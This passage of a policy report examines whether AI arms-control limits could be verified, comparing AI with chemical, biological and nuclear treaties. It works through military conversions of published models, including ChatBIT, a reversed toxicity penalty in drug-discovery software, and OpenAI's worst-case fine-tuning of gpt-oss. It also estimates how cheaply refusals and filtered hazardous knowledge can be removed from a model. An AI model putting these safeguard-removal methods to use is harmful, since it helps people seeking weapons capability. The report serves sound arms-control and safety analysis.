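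The difficulty of verifying biology only partly explains why the bioweapons verification protocol failed. The Bush administration also distrusted several arms-control treaties, and other governments disliked parts of the draft. The United States put conditions on chemical inspections too. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids samples from leaving the country. A government with a leading AI company would probably want similar exceptions.

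### The talks in 2026

BWC members agreed in December 2022 to set up a working group on strengthening the convention, whose subjects included compliance and verification. A draft from December 2025 recommended a further working group devoted to those two subjects, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*. So even a successful outcome might lead to more talks before any inspectors were appointed.

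After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report for the 2027 review conference. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress toward a body to review science and technology, including on how often it would report, but continued disagreement over controls on transfers of biological materials. The convention still had no inspectorate at the start of December 2026.

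President Trump offered a different route in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but few details followed. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that such a system could work without new legal powers by comparing the annual reports that members submit voluntarily with scientific papers and procurement notices. It could then flag oddities for a human analyst, such as a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing.

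In 2025, 113 of the BWC's 189 members submitted a report, but 74 of them restricted access to theirs. An AI system that used only public reports would therefore have 39 to read, and would put the most open countries under the most scrutiny. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) finds that 35 members had never submitted a report by mid-2025, mostly because they lacked staff and continuity, and less because of political resistance. AI could help those governments fill in the forms, but using it to check compliance has not gone beyond exploratory discussion, and the BWC has no body that could assess an AI system's findings or hear a government's reply. Better software would also not solve the problem that caused the protocol to fail, since a missing publication may mean a secret programme or a failed experiment.

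### Four fields side by side

The table also includes nuclear material, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects. AI has two columns because a single entry would be misleading in most rows.

| Property | Chemistry | Biology | Nuclear material | AI: large training runs | AI: fine-tuning and stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Some precursors; many are common | Almost none; nature supplies many pathogens | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Thousands of advanced chips | An existing model; few chips |
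| Meaningful quantity | Tonnes for an arsenal | One vial, which can regrow | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Thousands of chips for months | One copy |
| Physical traces | Residues can last months or longer | Some genetic traces; often ambiguous | Particles that last for years | Heat, power draw, substations | Almost none in storage |
| Number of sites | About 5,000 declared factories | Laboratories, hospitals, even breweries | About 1,300 under inspection | Few, unless split into clusters | Any office with a server |
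| Time to convert | Days to months | Possibly days | 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium | None for the building; months for the run | Hours to days |
| Destroying evidence | Hard | Easier, with sterilisation | Very hard | Easy for files; harder for power and purchase records | Minutes |
| Secrets exposed | Limited by matching tests | Strains and production methods | Plant design; little about other industries | Weights, code, data, other customers' work | The weights themselves |

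Those nuclear quantities are the IAEA's approximate amounts from which a state could make one bomb, and the conversion time is the agency's planning estimate. James Lewis recalls in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that early efforts to restrict biological weapons considered including breweries because brewing equipment can also grow pathogens.

### Large training runs

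AI most resembles nuclear plants in its reliance on a scarce input, chips, which have the narrow supply chain that Scher and Thiergart describe. A large run also needs thousands of chips for months, at a site with the substations and high energy density that Baker and colleagues point to. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated might pick up an undisguised run from its power draw.

The length of a training run matters as much as its size. The commercial chatbot in the invented data centre takes 145 days to train. If a challenge inspection were requested when training began, inspectors would arrive with most of the run still ahead, even on the CWC's slowest timetable of five days. The cyber-attack model takes only 35 hours to fine-tune, so the operator could finish it, copy it elsewhere and delete the local files more than three days before the inspectors entered the site.

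The number of sites is also manageable. If an agreement covered 100 large data centres, an inspectorate making 200 visits a year could inspect each one twice a year, whereas the average declared chemical factory is inspected about once every 25 years. A developer could split a run among clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips to stay below the agreement's size limit, but that would turn the hypothetical 20,000-chip centre into only four sites, still far fewer than the number of biology laboratories.

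Two rows in the table count against the comparison with factories. Enriching uranium leaves particles on the equipment, whereas a chip that has trained a prohibited model is physically the same as before. Inspectors who arrived after the training run would depend on logs, electricity bills and purchase records, and the operator controls the logs. An inspection would also expose far more than the work in question. The confidential re-runs that Baker and colleagues propose could become AI's equivalent of the chemical matching test, but they aren't ready.

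Inspectors could already check a file against a banned model by comparing their digital fingerprints. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a day's fine-tuning, or even a deliberate rounding error, would defeat the test.

### Fine-tuning, stored weights and know-how

In ideal conditions, a bacterium that divides every half hour becomes about a trillion bacteria, or roughly a gram, in 20 hours. If inspectors destroyed 99.9% of a culture, the remainder would need ten divisions, or five hours, to replace the loss. Verified destruction therefore means little for a bacterial stock. Sarin doesn't regrow, so when the OPCW certifies that a country has destroyed a tonne, the country's stockpile is a tonne smaller.

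Model weights are like a biological culture in that one overlooked copy is enough to restore the whole stock. Converting civilian work to prohibited use can also be quick. The drug-discovery model produced its list of possible weapons within hours. Evidence is easier to remove afterwards in AI than in biology, where a sterilised laboratory may still contain genetic material and its workers may carry antibodies, which is one reason VEREX considered medical examinations. The ease of removing evidence strengthens Lamberth and Scharre's warning that a state could change its software as soon as the inspectors left.

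AI has two advantages over biology for verification at this stage. First, the bacterium that causes anthrax lives in soil in many countries, so a government can start a weapons programme without buying or stealing anything rare. The weights of a leading AI model have to come from a large training run, a published file or a theft, which gives the parties to an agreement a chance to act earlier. Second, running a model requires chips, while growing a bacterium requires only warm broth. This second advantage is small when someone needs to run only a few copies of the model.

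Know-how is hard to inspect in every field. Smith and colleagues describe biological research as widely distributed and often the same in form whether its purpose is peaceful or prohibited. The same is true of computer vision papers. Chemists have known how to make sarin since the 1930s, but the CWC still works because a weapons programme has to obtain ingredients and build a plant. Someone who knows how to fine-tune a published AI model already has the main thing they need, because the model is public.

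### Is AI worse than biology?

The comparison with biology may be too optimistic. Lewis argues in a piece for CEPA that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and difficult to deploy, and that they may infect the attacker. If he is right, self-restraint has helped the BWC for fifty years. An army that wants software to pick targets or break into networks has no comparable reason to hold back. It will also use AI every day, so a rival learns almost nothing from seeing AI work in a military building.

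This argument about incentives is a good reason to expect more cheating on an AI agreement than on the BWC, other things being equal, although self-restraint didn't stop the Soviet Union from running a large secret programme in breach of the convention. It is less relevant to detection. The pessimist is probably right about detection for small models, because copying and deletion are both easier than in a laboratory. The claim looks wrong for the largest training runs, because a country would struggle to hide a 100-megawatt load, whereas it could hide a pathogen laboratory in an ordinary hospital.

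Lewis considers calls for AI agreements premature, partly because of verification problems, and would amend existing treaties instead. That might work for models that help with biological weapons, but no existing treaty could be extended to limit the size of training runs.

### Can counting chips make AI easier than either?

Optimists about verification argue first that advanced chips, AI's key input, may be scarcer than the inputs to chemistry or even nuclear power. Many countries have uranium ore, and dozens can make chemical precursors, but only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. Engineers might also build location checks into chips, which nobody can do with a chemical such as phosphorus trichloride.

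Optimists have a strong case that a cap on total computing could be verified. But inspectors can test a uranium sample to see how far it has been enriched, whereas a chip doesn't change as the work done on it becomes more dangerous. Inspectors who only counted chips would therefore miss a small targeting model.

Tracking a scarce input also works best when it begins before the stock has spread. Companies have already bought large numbers of chips, resold some and smuggled others, so each side would have to start by declaring its stock, and the other could not fully check that declaration. Syria's false declaration has occupied inspectors for more than a decade, even though the chemicals involved leave residues. Even in the nuclear field, Wasil and colleagues recount, it was an opposition group that revealed Iran's secret work in 2002, and the IAEA inspected afterwards.

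Finally, the parties would have to agree on the limit. CEPA recalls that China, in talks on conventional weapons, deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Countries could do the same with a limit on compute. A country with fewer chips would want a low cap, and a country with more efficient training methods could accept a cap that hurt its rival more.

### What would move AI from one column to the other

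AI would become more like biology to verify if training needed less compute. The American rule of November 2026 lets a data centre rent at most 757 H200 chips to Chinese companies without a licence. At the working speed assumed for the invented site, those chips perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The commercial chatbot needs 10²⁶, some 42 times as many. If better methods halve the compute needed for the same ability every year, that chatbot could be trained on those chips in 90 days after about five and a half years of progress. If they cut it by two-thirds a year, it would take about three and a half years. An agreement that relied on large sites would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring more harmless data centres under inspection.

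Publishing a model's weights has the same effect immediately. Everyone who downloads them starts from the right-hand column of the table, however large and visible the original training run was. Anyone who steals unreleased weights starts there too, so the security of a few companies' servers affects how verifiable the whole field is.

Changes in chip supply could make AI easier or harder to verify. If production became even more concentrated and manufacturers recorded every buyer, chips would be more like plutonium. If China learns to make comparable chips in volume, outsiders could lose track of part of the supply.

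The computing power needed to run a model could matter more than either. If the most dangerous uses came to require thousands of chips working for weeks on a single problem, even a stolen or fine-tuned model would need a large site that draws a lot of power. Inspectors could then look for the use of a model as well as its training. If the same uses needed only eight chips, inspectors would have as little to look for as if they were searching for a single vial.

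## Turning a civilian model into a military or weapons system

Hickey argues that the longer a technology takes to convert from civilian to military use, the easier it is to tell the two uses apart. With AI, some parts of the conversion are much faster than others. Someone who wants a military or weapons system must obtain a capable model, adapt it, get past its refusals, connect it to data, sensors or weapons, and then test and field the result. The early steps can cost less than a used car and are almost invisible to an observer. The later ones can take months or years and often appear in budgets and contracts.

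### Obtaining a capable model

Training a model from scratch is the expensive way to get one. A standard estimate of the compute multiplies 6 by the number of parameters, which are the individual weights, and by the number of tokens, which are the word fragments in the training data. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the software traces the error back and works out a correction. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data, this gives:

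6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) assume that an NVIDIA H100 chip runs at 34% of its maximum speed and rents for $4 an hour. At those rates, the training run takes 5.2 million chip-hours and costs about $21 million, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. The hypothetical data centre with 20,000 chips would need about nine days, and a meter on its power cable would probably register the run.

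Most people who want to convert a civilian model can download one, because companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published the weights of some of their models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) estimates that published models are only six to twelve months behind the best unpublished ones. The download is free. The hosting website may log it, but anyone who has a copy can pass it on, and export rules on weights come too late once a model is public. A government can also buy access from the developer or try to steal unpublished weights.

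### Fine-tuning and limits on large runs

Suppose an army's engineers download the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tune it on 1 billion tokens of military text. The same formula gives:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is 1/15,000 of the original training run, because the engineers use 1/15,000 of the data. It would take about 350 H100-hours and cost about $1,400. Sixteen chips running at the working speed assumed for the invented data centre would finish in 18 hours, and the whole data centre would finish in under a minute.

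A rule that covered only training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would catch the original run but miss the conversion, which falls below that threshold by a factor of about 2,400. Lowering the threshold to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to catch the conversion would be impractical, because inspectors would have to look into every job that occupied the invented data centre for more than 50 seconds and every laboratory that kept sixteen chips busy overnight. The rule could instead count the compute used to train the starting weights, but it would also cover a bank that fine-tuned the same model to answer customers' questions.

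Monitoring large training runs still has some value. Fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities that the original training produced, so a cap on large runs limits the capability of the models available for conversion. But a cap doesn't reveal who is converting a model or why, and it doesn't affect models that developers have already published.

Hickey points out that fine-tuning data reveal more about a developer's aims than the original training data, which are much larger and more general. But a billion tokens of text takes up only a few gigabytes and fits on a memory stick, so inspectors would need the developer's cooperation or a whistleblower to find the data.

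### ChatBIT

The best-known military conversion of a published model is ChatBIT, a Chinese chatbot built from Meta's Llama. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report reprinted by Dawn, traces it to an academic paper from June 2024. The paper's six authors came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They started from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024). They wanted a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions.

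The conversion probably cost very little. The researchers reportedly used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record was 1,000 tokens long, which is a guess, the fine-tuning took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or $26 of H100 time.

The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* gives ChatBIT's claimed performance as about 90% of that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. The claim comes from ChatBIT's developers, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese army put the model into service. The case shows that researchers linked to an army can adapt a published model and want to, but it is weak evidence that they gained much by doing so.

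Outsiders learned of ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper, and the press reported on it more than four months later. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce it against people who already had the files. A few days after the press report, according to Fortune (2024), Meta allowed American military contractors to use Llama. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, describes the permitted uses as cybersecurity and intelligence, which are close to ChatBIT's purpose. Meta's policy now depended on who was using the model, and no one could tell from the weights whether a user had permission.

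### The drug-discovery model

A conversion can need even less computing than ChatBIT did. The 40,000 possible biochemical weapons that The Ploughshares Monitor describes came from an experiment published in 2022 by scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. They ran it after being invited to speak at a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons. Their software proposed new molecules and scored them, normally giving lower scores to those likely to be poisonous. For the experiment, the scientists reversed that penalty so that the software favoured toxicity. It produced the list in under six hours, including some known nerve agents.

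The scientists did not train a large model, so a limit on training compute would not have applied. But they produced only predictions of toxicity, which can be wrong, and made none of the molecules. A weapons programme would still have had to work out which candidates it could make, obtain the ingredients, produce them without killing its own staff, and find a way to deliver them. The experiment shows only how quickly someone can convert a design tool.

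### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least $1 million to spend on chips, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Under Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions, $1 million buys about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 700 times the compute used for the fine-tuning run in the example above, but about a twentieth of that used for the original training.

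The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. The team then made two specialised versions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. One practised biology with a web browser and specialist data, and the other practised on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused requests. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, a stronger unpublished OpenAI model of the time, on only one measure, by one point. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models performed about equally on average.

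The hacking version hardly improved. Like the other models, it solved none of five simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach its "High" danger level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. The researchers acknowledge that they had little training data, used simple tools and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Even so, they made a serious attempt, with better methods than most attackers have.

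The hacking result also explains why relying on these findings now would be risky. If a model fails because it is poor at long tasks in general, the next general-purpose model may succeed without any military fine-tuning. Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that the US government restricted in June 2026, was already strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker who started with a published model of that quality would need to do much less to convert it.

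### Getting past refusals

Developers train models to refuse requests late in training, which usually leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing protections of this kind. For many models with published weights, users don't even need to do this training, because other people have already released versions that don't refuse. A user who has only paid access to a model can't change its weights and has to look for wording that gets past the safeguards. The developer can watch for these attempts and close the account.

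A government with enough money can ask a developer to adapt a civilian model for military use. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Some refusals would get in the way of lawful military work, since an officer who asks about explosives may be planning to clear a minefield. The request, which inspecting a data centre could not have revealed, became public because The Intercept, a news site, sued for the records.

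### Removing the knowledge instead

Because refusals are easy to remove, some developers try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model by filtering documents on dangerous subjects out of the training data. Anyone converting the model then has to teach it the missing material, which should take more work than removing refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on full data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents without harming the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant science, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood.

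Ten thousand steps is inexpensive for a model of this size. Maiwald and colleagues treat the end of that attack as the point where the lost ability returns, and estimate that one run would cost about $50. In their own experiment, they trained protein models, which predict the properties of proteins, with and without data on viruses. Filtering out the viral data made the models worse at viral proteins and left the rest of their performance almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

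In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) periodically adjust a model during training to make it worse at the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and measured how much medical text it took to bring a model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, it took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with this suppression.

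The table puts these results on one scale, using the formula above and the chip prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed. The protein model figures are also theirs.

| Job | Calculation (FLOP) | H100 time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 million hours | $21 million |
| Fine-tune that model on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 350 hours | $1,400 |
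| Restore viral knowledge to a 3-billion-parameter protein model | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 12 to 20 hours | $47 to $79 |
| Complete the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours | $42 |
| Undo the suppression by Glarou and Jaggi | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 38 seconds | 4 cents |

The 20-fold gain in the last row is therefore an increase from about 2 seconds to 38. The method does look better on larger models, since its advantage over filtering was only threefold at 113 million parameters. Even after the suppressed models had caught up with filtered ones on medical text, they also remained somewhat worse on medical questions. But if the 70-billion-parameter model needed the same share of its original training data, about 0.01%, undoing the suppression would cost roughly $2,100. Nobody has tested this at that size, and the share could well be larger, but it would have to be much larger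 for the cost to be an obstacle to a government.

For attackers with little money or skill, finding the right data may be the more serious obstacle. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences that its developers had trained without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Less than one H100-hour of fine-tuning on some viruses was enough for the model to handle a closely related species it had never seen. Far more training brought little or no improvement on more distant relatives, so an attacker would need data fairly close to the virus of interest. After 29 hours of fine-tuning, Evo 2's predictions about mutations still had a correlation of only 0.16 with laboratory measurements, so regaining lost ability doesn't necessarily produce a useful tool.

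Filtering also fails if the user supplies the information along with the question. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A separate protection reduced this ability, but no combination of protections they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Military users normally work by supplying documents. Intelligence analysts, for example, want answers from last night's reports, which no developer could have put in the training data.

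### Commercial models on military networks

The US armed forces mostly buy their models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. Over 1.3 million people had used it within five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed to put their technology on classified networks as well.

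AI developers also work with weapons makers. Help Net Security lists partnerships between OpenAI and Anduril, Microsoft and Palantir, and Meta and Lockheed Martin. Some of the weapons makers' systems assign tasks to drones or propose targets and ways to attack them. The model in such a system may be nearly the same as the one that helps students with essays.

Anthropic was left out of the May agreements because of a dispute over limits on how its AI could be used. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that in February 2026 the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The military had already been using Claude, Anthropic's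 model, on classified systems for some time. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says this use reportedly included the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

OpenAI's contracts also set limits, forbidding the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that OpenAI's tools for classified work run only on cloud networks and not on edge servers, which are computers close to where the work happens, such as in a vehicle. A drone that lost its connection therefore could not use the model. OpenAI can check this restriction more easily than a promise about purpose because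 it knows where its software runs, but a foreign government would have to take the company's word for it.

### Connecting, testing and fielding

Many people who work on military technology regard the model as the cheap part. An army also needs classified data to adapt it, secure computers to run it, links to sensors and weapons, months of testing and trained operators. Hickey counts such items in the cost of conversion and observes that the hardware is much less adaptable than the model. For example, Aegis, an American missile-defence system, can intercept short- and medium-range missiles. A better model might predict the path of a long-range missile, but Aegis would probably need new hardware to stop it.

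The American experience suggests that even installing a finished model is slow. OpenAI and xAI won their contracts in July 2025. Their chatbots reached GenAI.mil more than 13 months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Replacing Claude has also been slow. The Pentagon made its designation in March, and in September it was still preparing to move the last classified work to other models by October, in what officials called a fast-tracked migration (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Some of the delay must have been legal or bureaucratic, so these dates don't measure the technical difficulty, and a government at war would move faster.

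Fielding weapons in large numbers costs far more than anything in the table. The Trump administration asked Congress for nearly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* says the request is now in doubt after the Democrats won both houses. Most outsiders could learn of a programme that size from the budget alone. A more secretive state would not publish the figure, but it would still have to build the drones, train crews and hold exercises where satellites could see them.

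These later stages show that a system is military, which helps if an agreement bans a type of weapon. They help less if the agreement bans only some uses of AI in weapons, because someone watching a drone exercise can't tell whether a person or a model chose the targets.

### Laboratory skill

For biological weapons, the argument that the model is the easy part to obtain assumes that laboratory skill is harder to come by. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that gene-therapy researchers commonly use. All participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading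 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

Few people in either group completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

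The participants' experience fits OpenAI's finding about protocols. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong genetic sequences or materials for a harder task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence that chatbots from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but so few people finished that it can't rule out a moderate benefit. The models are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial has tested newer ones. A government programme would employ trained virologists, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps them.

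The organisers also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A real group would have to buy or steal these, which gives suppliers and police a chance to notice. The trial leaves out this step, so the complete task would be harder than its results suggest.

### Where the cheap part is most of the weapon

The later stages provide the most protection against pathogens, nerve agents and armed drones, because somebody has to grow, make or build them. They provide much less protection when a model is used for intelligence analysis, because an intelligence agency already has the documents and secure computer that a tool like ChatBIT needs.

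Cyber-attack is the hardest case because the model produces software and the target is already connected to a network. In the invented data centre, the engineers made the cyber-attack model with 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning, which would cost about $3.3 million at the same chip prices. They would still need to study the target and test the attack, and a failed attempt might alert the victim. But an agency that already breaks into foreign networks has staff, tools and practice ranges for that work. It would build nothing that a satellite could photograph, and the victim might be the first outsider to see the finished system.

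## Exemptions for safety, defensive and evaluation research

A workable ban needs a protective exemption, a clause that permits otherwise banned work when people do it for defence, safety or testing. A company that tests banks' defences needs software that can break into computers, and the cyber-attack model in the invented data centre may be meant for that purpose. If a treaty banned all models like it, honest testers would stop using them while criminals carried on. Similarly, chemists need real nerve agent to find out whether a detector works, and AI developers can't learn whether a model would help someone make a weapon without asking it for that help.

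The exemption can also be used to conceal prohibited work, because defenders and attackers study the same things. Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that anyone who develops defences against a germ must understand how it causes disease, evades the immune system and spreads, as must anyone who develops it as a weapon. In 2004 an official at a planned American biodefence centre summarised its threat-assessment work in terms that would also describe a weapons programme: "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse".

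### Biodefence without a ceiling

The BWC permits protective work but sets no limit on quantities or on the number of laboratories. In 1986 its members agreed to submit annual reports, but this agreement isn't legally binding. Article I doesn't mention research. As a result, nothing in the treaty restrained the growth of American biodefence. Annual federal spending on it rose from $414 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005. Enemark considers most of this work purely defensive.

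On 4 September 2001, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading bacteria, filled with a harmless substitute.
- In Bacchus, the Defense Department built a small production plant from commercially available parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It made only harmless stand-ins for anthrax.
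- In Jefferson, the Defense Department planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax that resisted a vaccine, and to test the American vaccine against it.

Enemark describes the Jefferson strain as already made, but a Pentagon spokeswoman quoted by Brugger in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* said that work had not begun and was waiting for legal reviews. Enemark cautions that nearly everything known about the three projects comes from the same three journalists.

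The government maintained that all the work was lawful because the projects had defensive aims, the quantities were small, and lawyers had reviewed the projects. CIA officials added that the bomblets had no fuses and so weren't working weapons. American law may have encouraged this view, since the 1990 statute that implements the treaty exempts delivery systems as well as germs if they are held for protective purposes.

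The treaty's own wording is stricter. The first paragraph of Article I, on germs and toxins, allows for protective purposes. The second, on weapons and delivery equipment, has no such exception and bans whatever is "designed" for hostile use. Enemark reads "designed" as referring to how an object is engineered, so a bomblet that spreads bacteria is illegal whatever its owner intends. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, has said that it was never meant to allow delivery devices for defence. Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, justifies the difference on the grounds that many germs have peaceful uses but most delivery systems don't, and that a government losing a war might use a weapon it originally built for study.

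On this reading, Clear Vision was probably a breach. The missing fuse is a weak defence because the treaty also bans equipment. Bacchus is doubtful because the plant could have produced a weapon if its operators had used anthrax. Jefferson is the easiest to justify, since the strain already existed in Russia and the planned quantity was a gram or less. But even a gram of vaccine-resistant anthrax would alarm a rival who found it in a secret military project.

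The secrecy itself also did damage. According to Rosenberg, the United States had left all this work out of its annual reports under the convention. A European official told Brugger that the revelations would make it easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefence. Enemark sees a double standard in a 2005 report in which the State Department treated Chinese studies of airborne bacteria as grounds for suspicion while American laboratories planned similar research.

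American officials objected to tighter rules on practical grounds. The Pentagon spokeswoman said that the inspection protocol the United States had rejected that July "would make it very hard to do biodefense." Rosenberg answers that governments could declare the existence and location of biodefense projects while keeping sensitive results secret. She notes that after the disclosures the Pentagon said it had lost no critical information. The Pentagon had a motive to play down the damage, but if its statement was true, declaring the projects beforehand would have done little harm.

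### Chemical defence with a ceiling

The CWC also permits protective work, but it limits how much of the most dangerous chemicals, those on Schedule 1, a country may have and where it may make them. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives these figures:

| Where | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Through the facilities below |
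| One small-scale facility | The same four | Reaction vessels of at most 100 litres each and 500 litres in total, not counting the smallest | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kilograms a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kilograms a year each | Yes |
| Other laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 grams a year each | No |

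A university may make a few grams of a nerve agent for medical research without declaring it to inspectors, but a defence laboratory must declare even one gram made for protective work.

A government must declare a new production facility at least 180 days before it starts work. Each year the government reports what the facility made and used, for what purpose, and what it expects to make next year. It may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, normally with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on. The OPCW, which runs the treaty, also collects information on members' chemical defence programmes as a whole, and its *Declarations Handbook* (2022) has a separate section for this.

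A defence laboratory that follows these rules may still have bad intentions, and a tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people. But inspectors can check stocks against a fixed limit at a short list of sites, and a larger stock or an undeclared plant is a violation whatever the government says it is for. If the BWC had contained similar rules, Bacchus would have been either a declared facility or a clear violation.

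Members have also relaxed treaty rules that caused practical problems. A member can now notify the inspectors of a shipment of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical diagnosis, at the time of transfer instead of 30 days ahead.

### Testing and building dangerous models

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help someone do serious harm. Testers often remove the model's safeguards to find the upper limit of that help, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Hong and colleagues did for their trial with novices. An inspector who saw only OpenAI's training runs on biology and hacking would have had reason to suspect a weapons programme.

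The evaluation leaves behind a set of questions, answers and transcripts, and a model without refusals if the testers made one. A foreign intelligence service would probably want the model most. Someone with less skill might get more from transcripts that show which answers experts judged correct. Attackers also target evaluators, and METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, reported two security incidents in the spring of 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. Later, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

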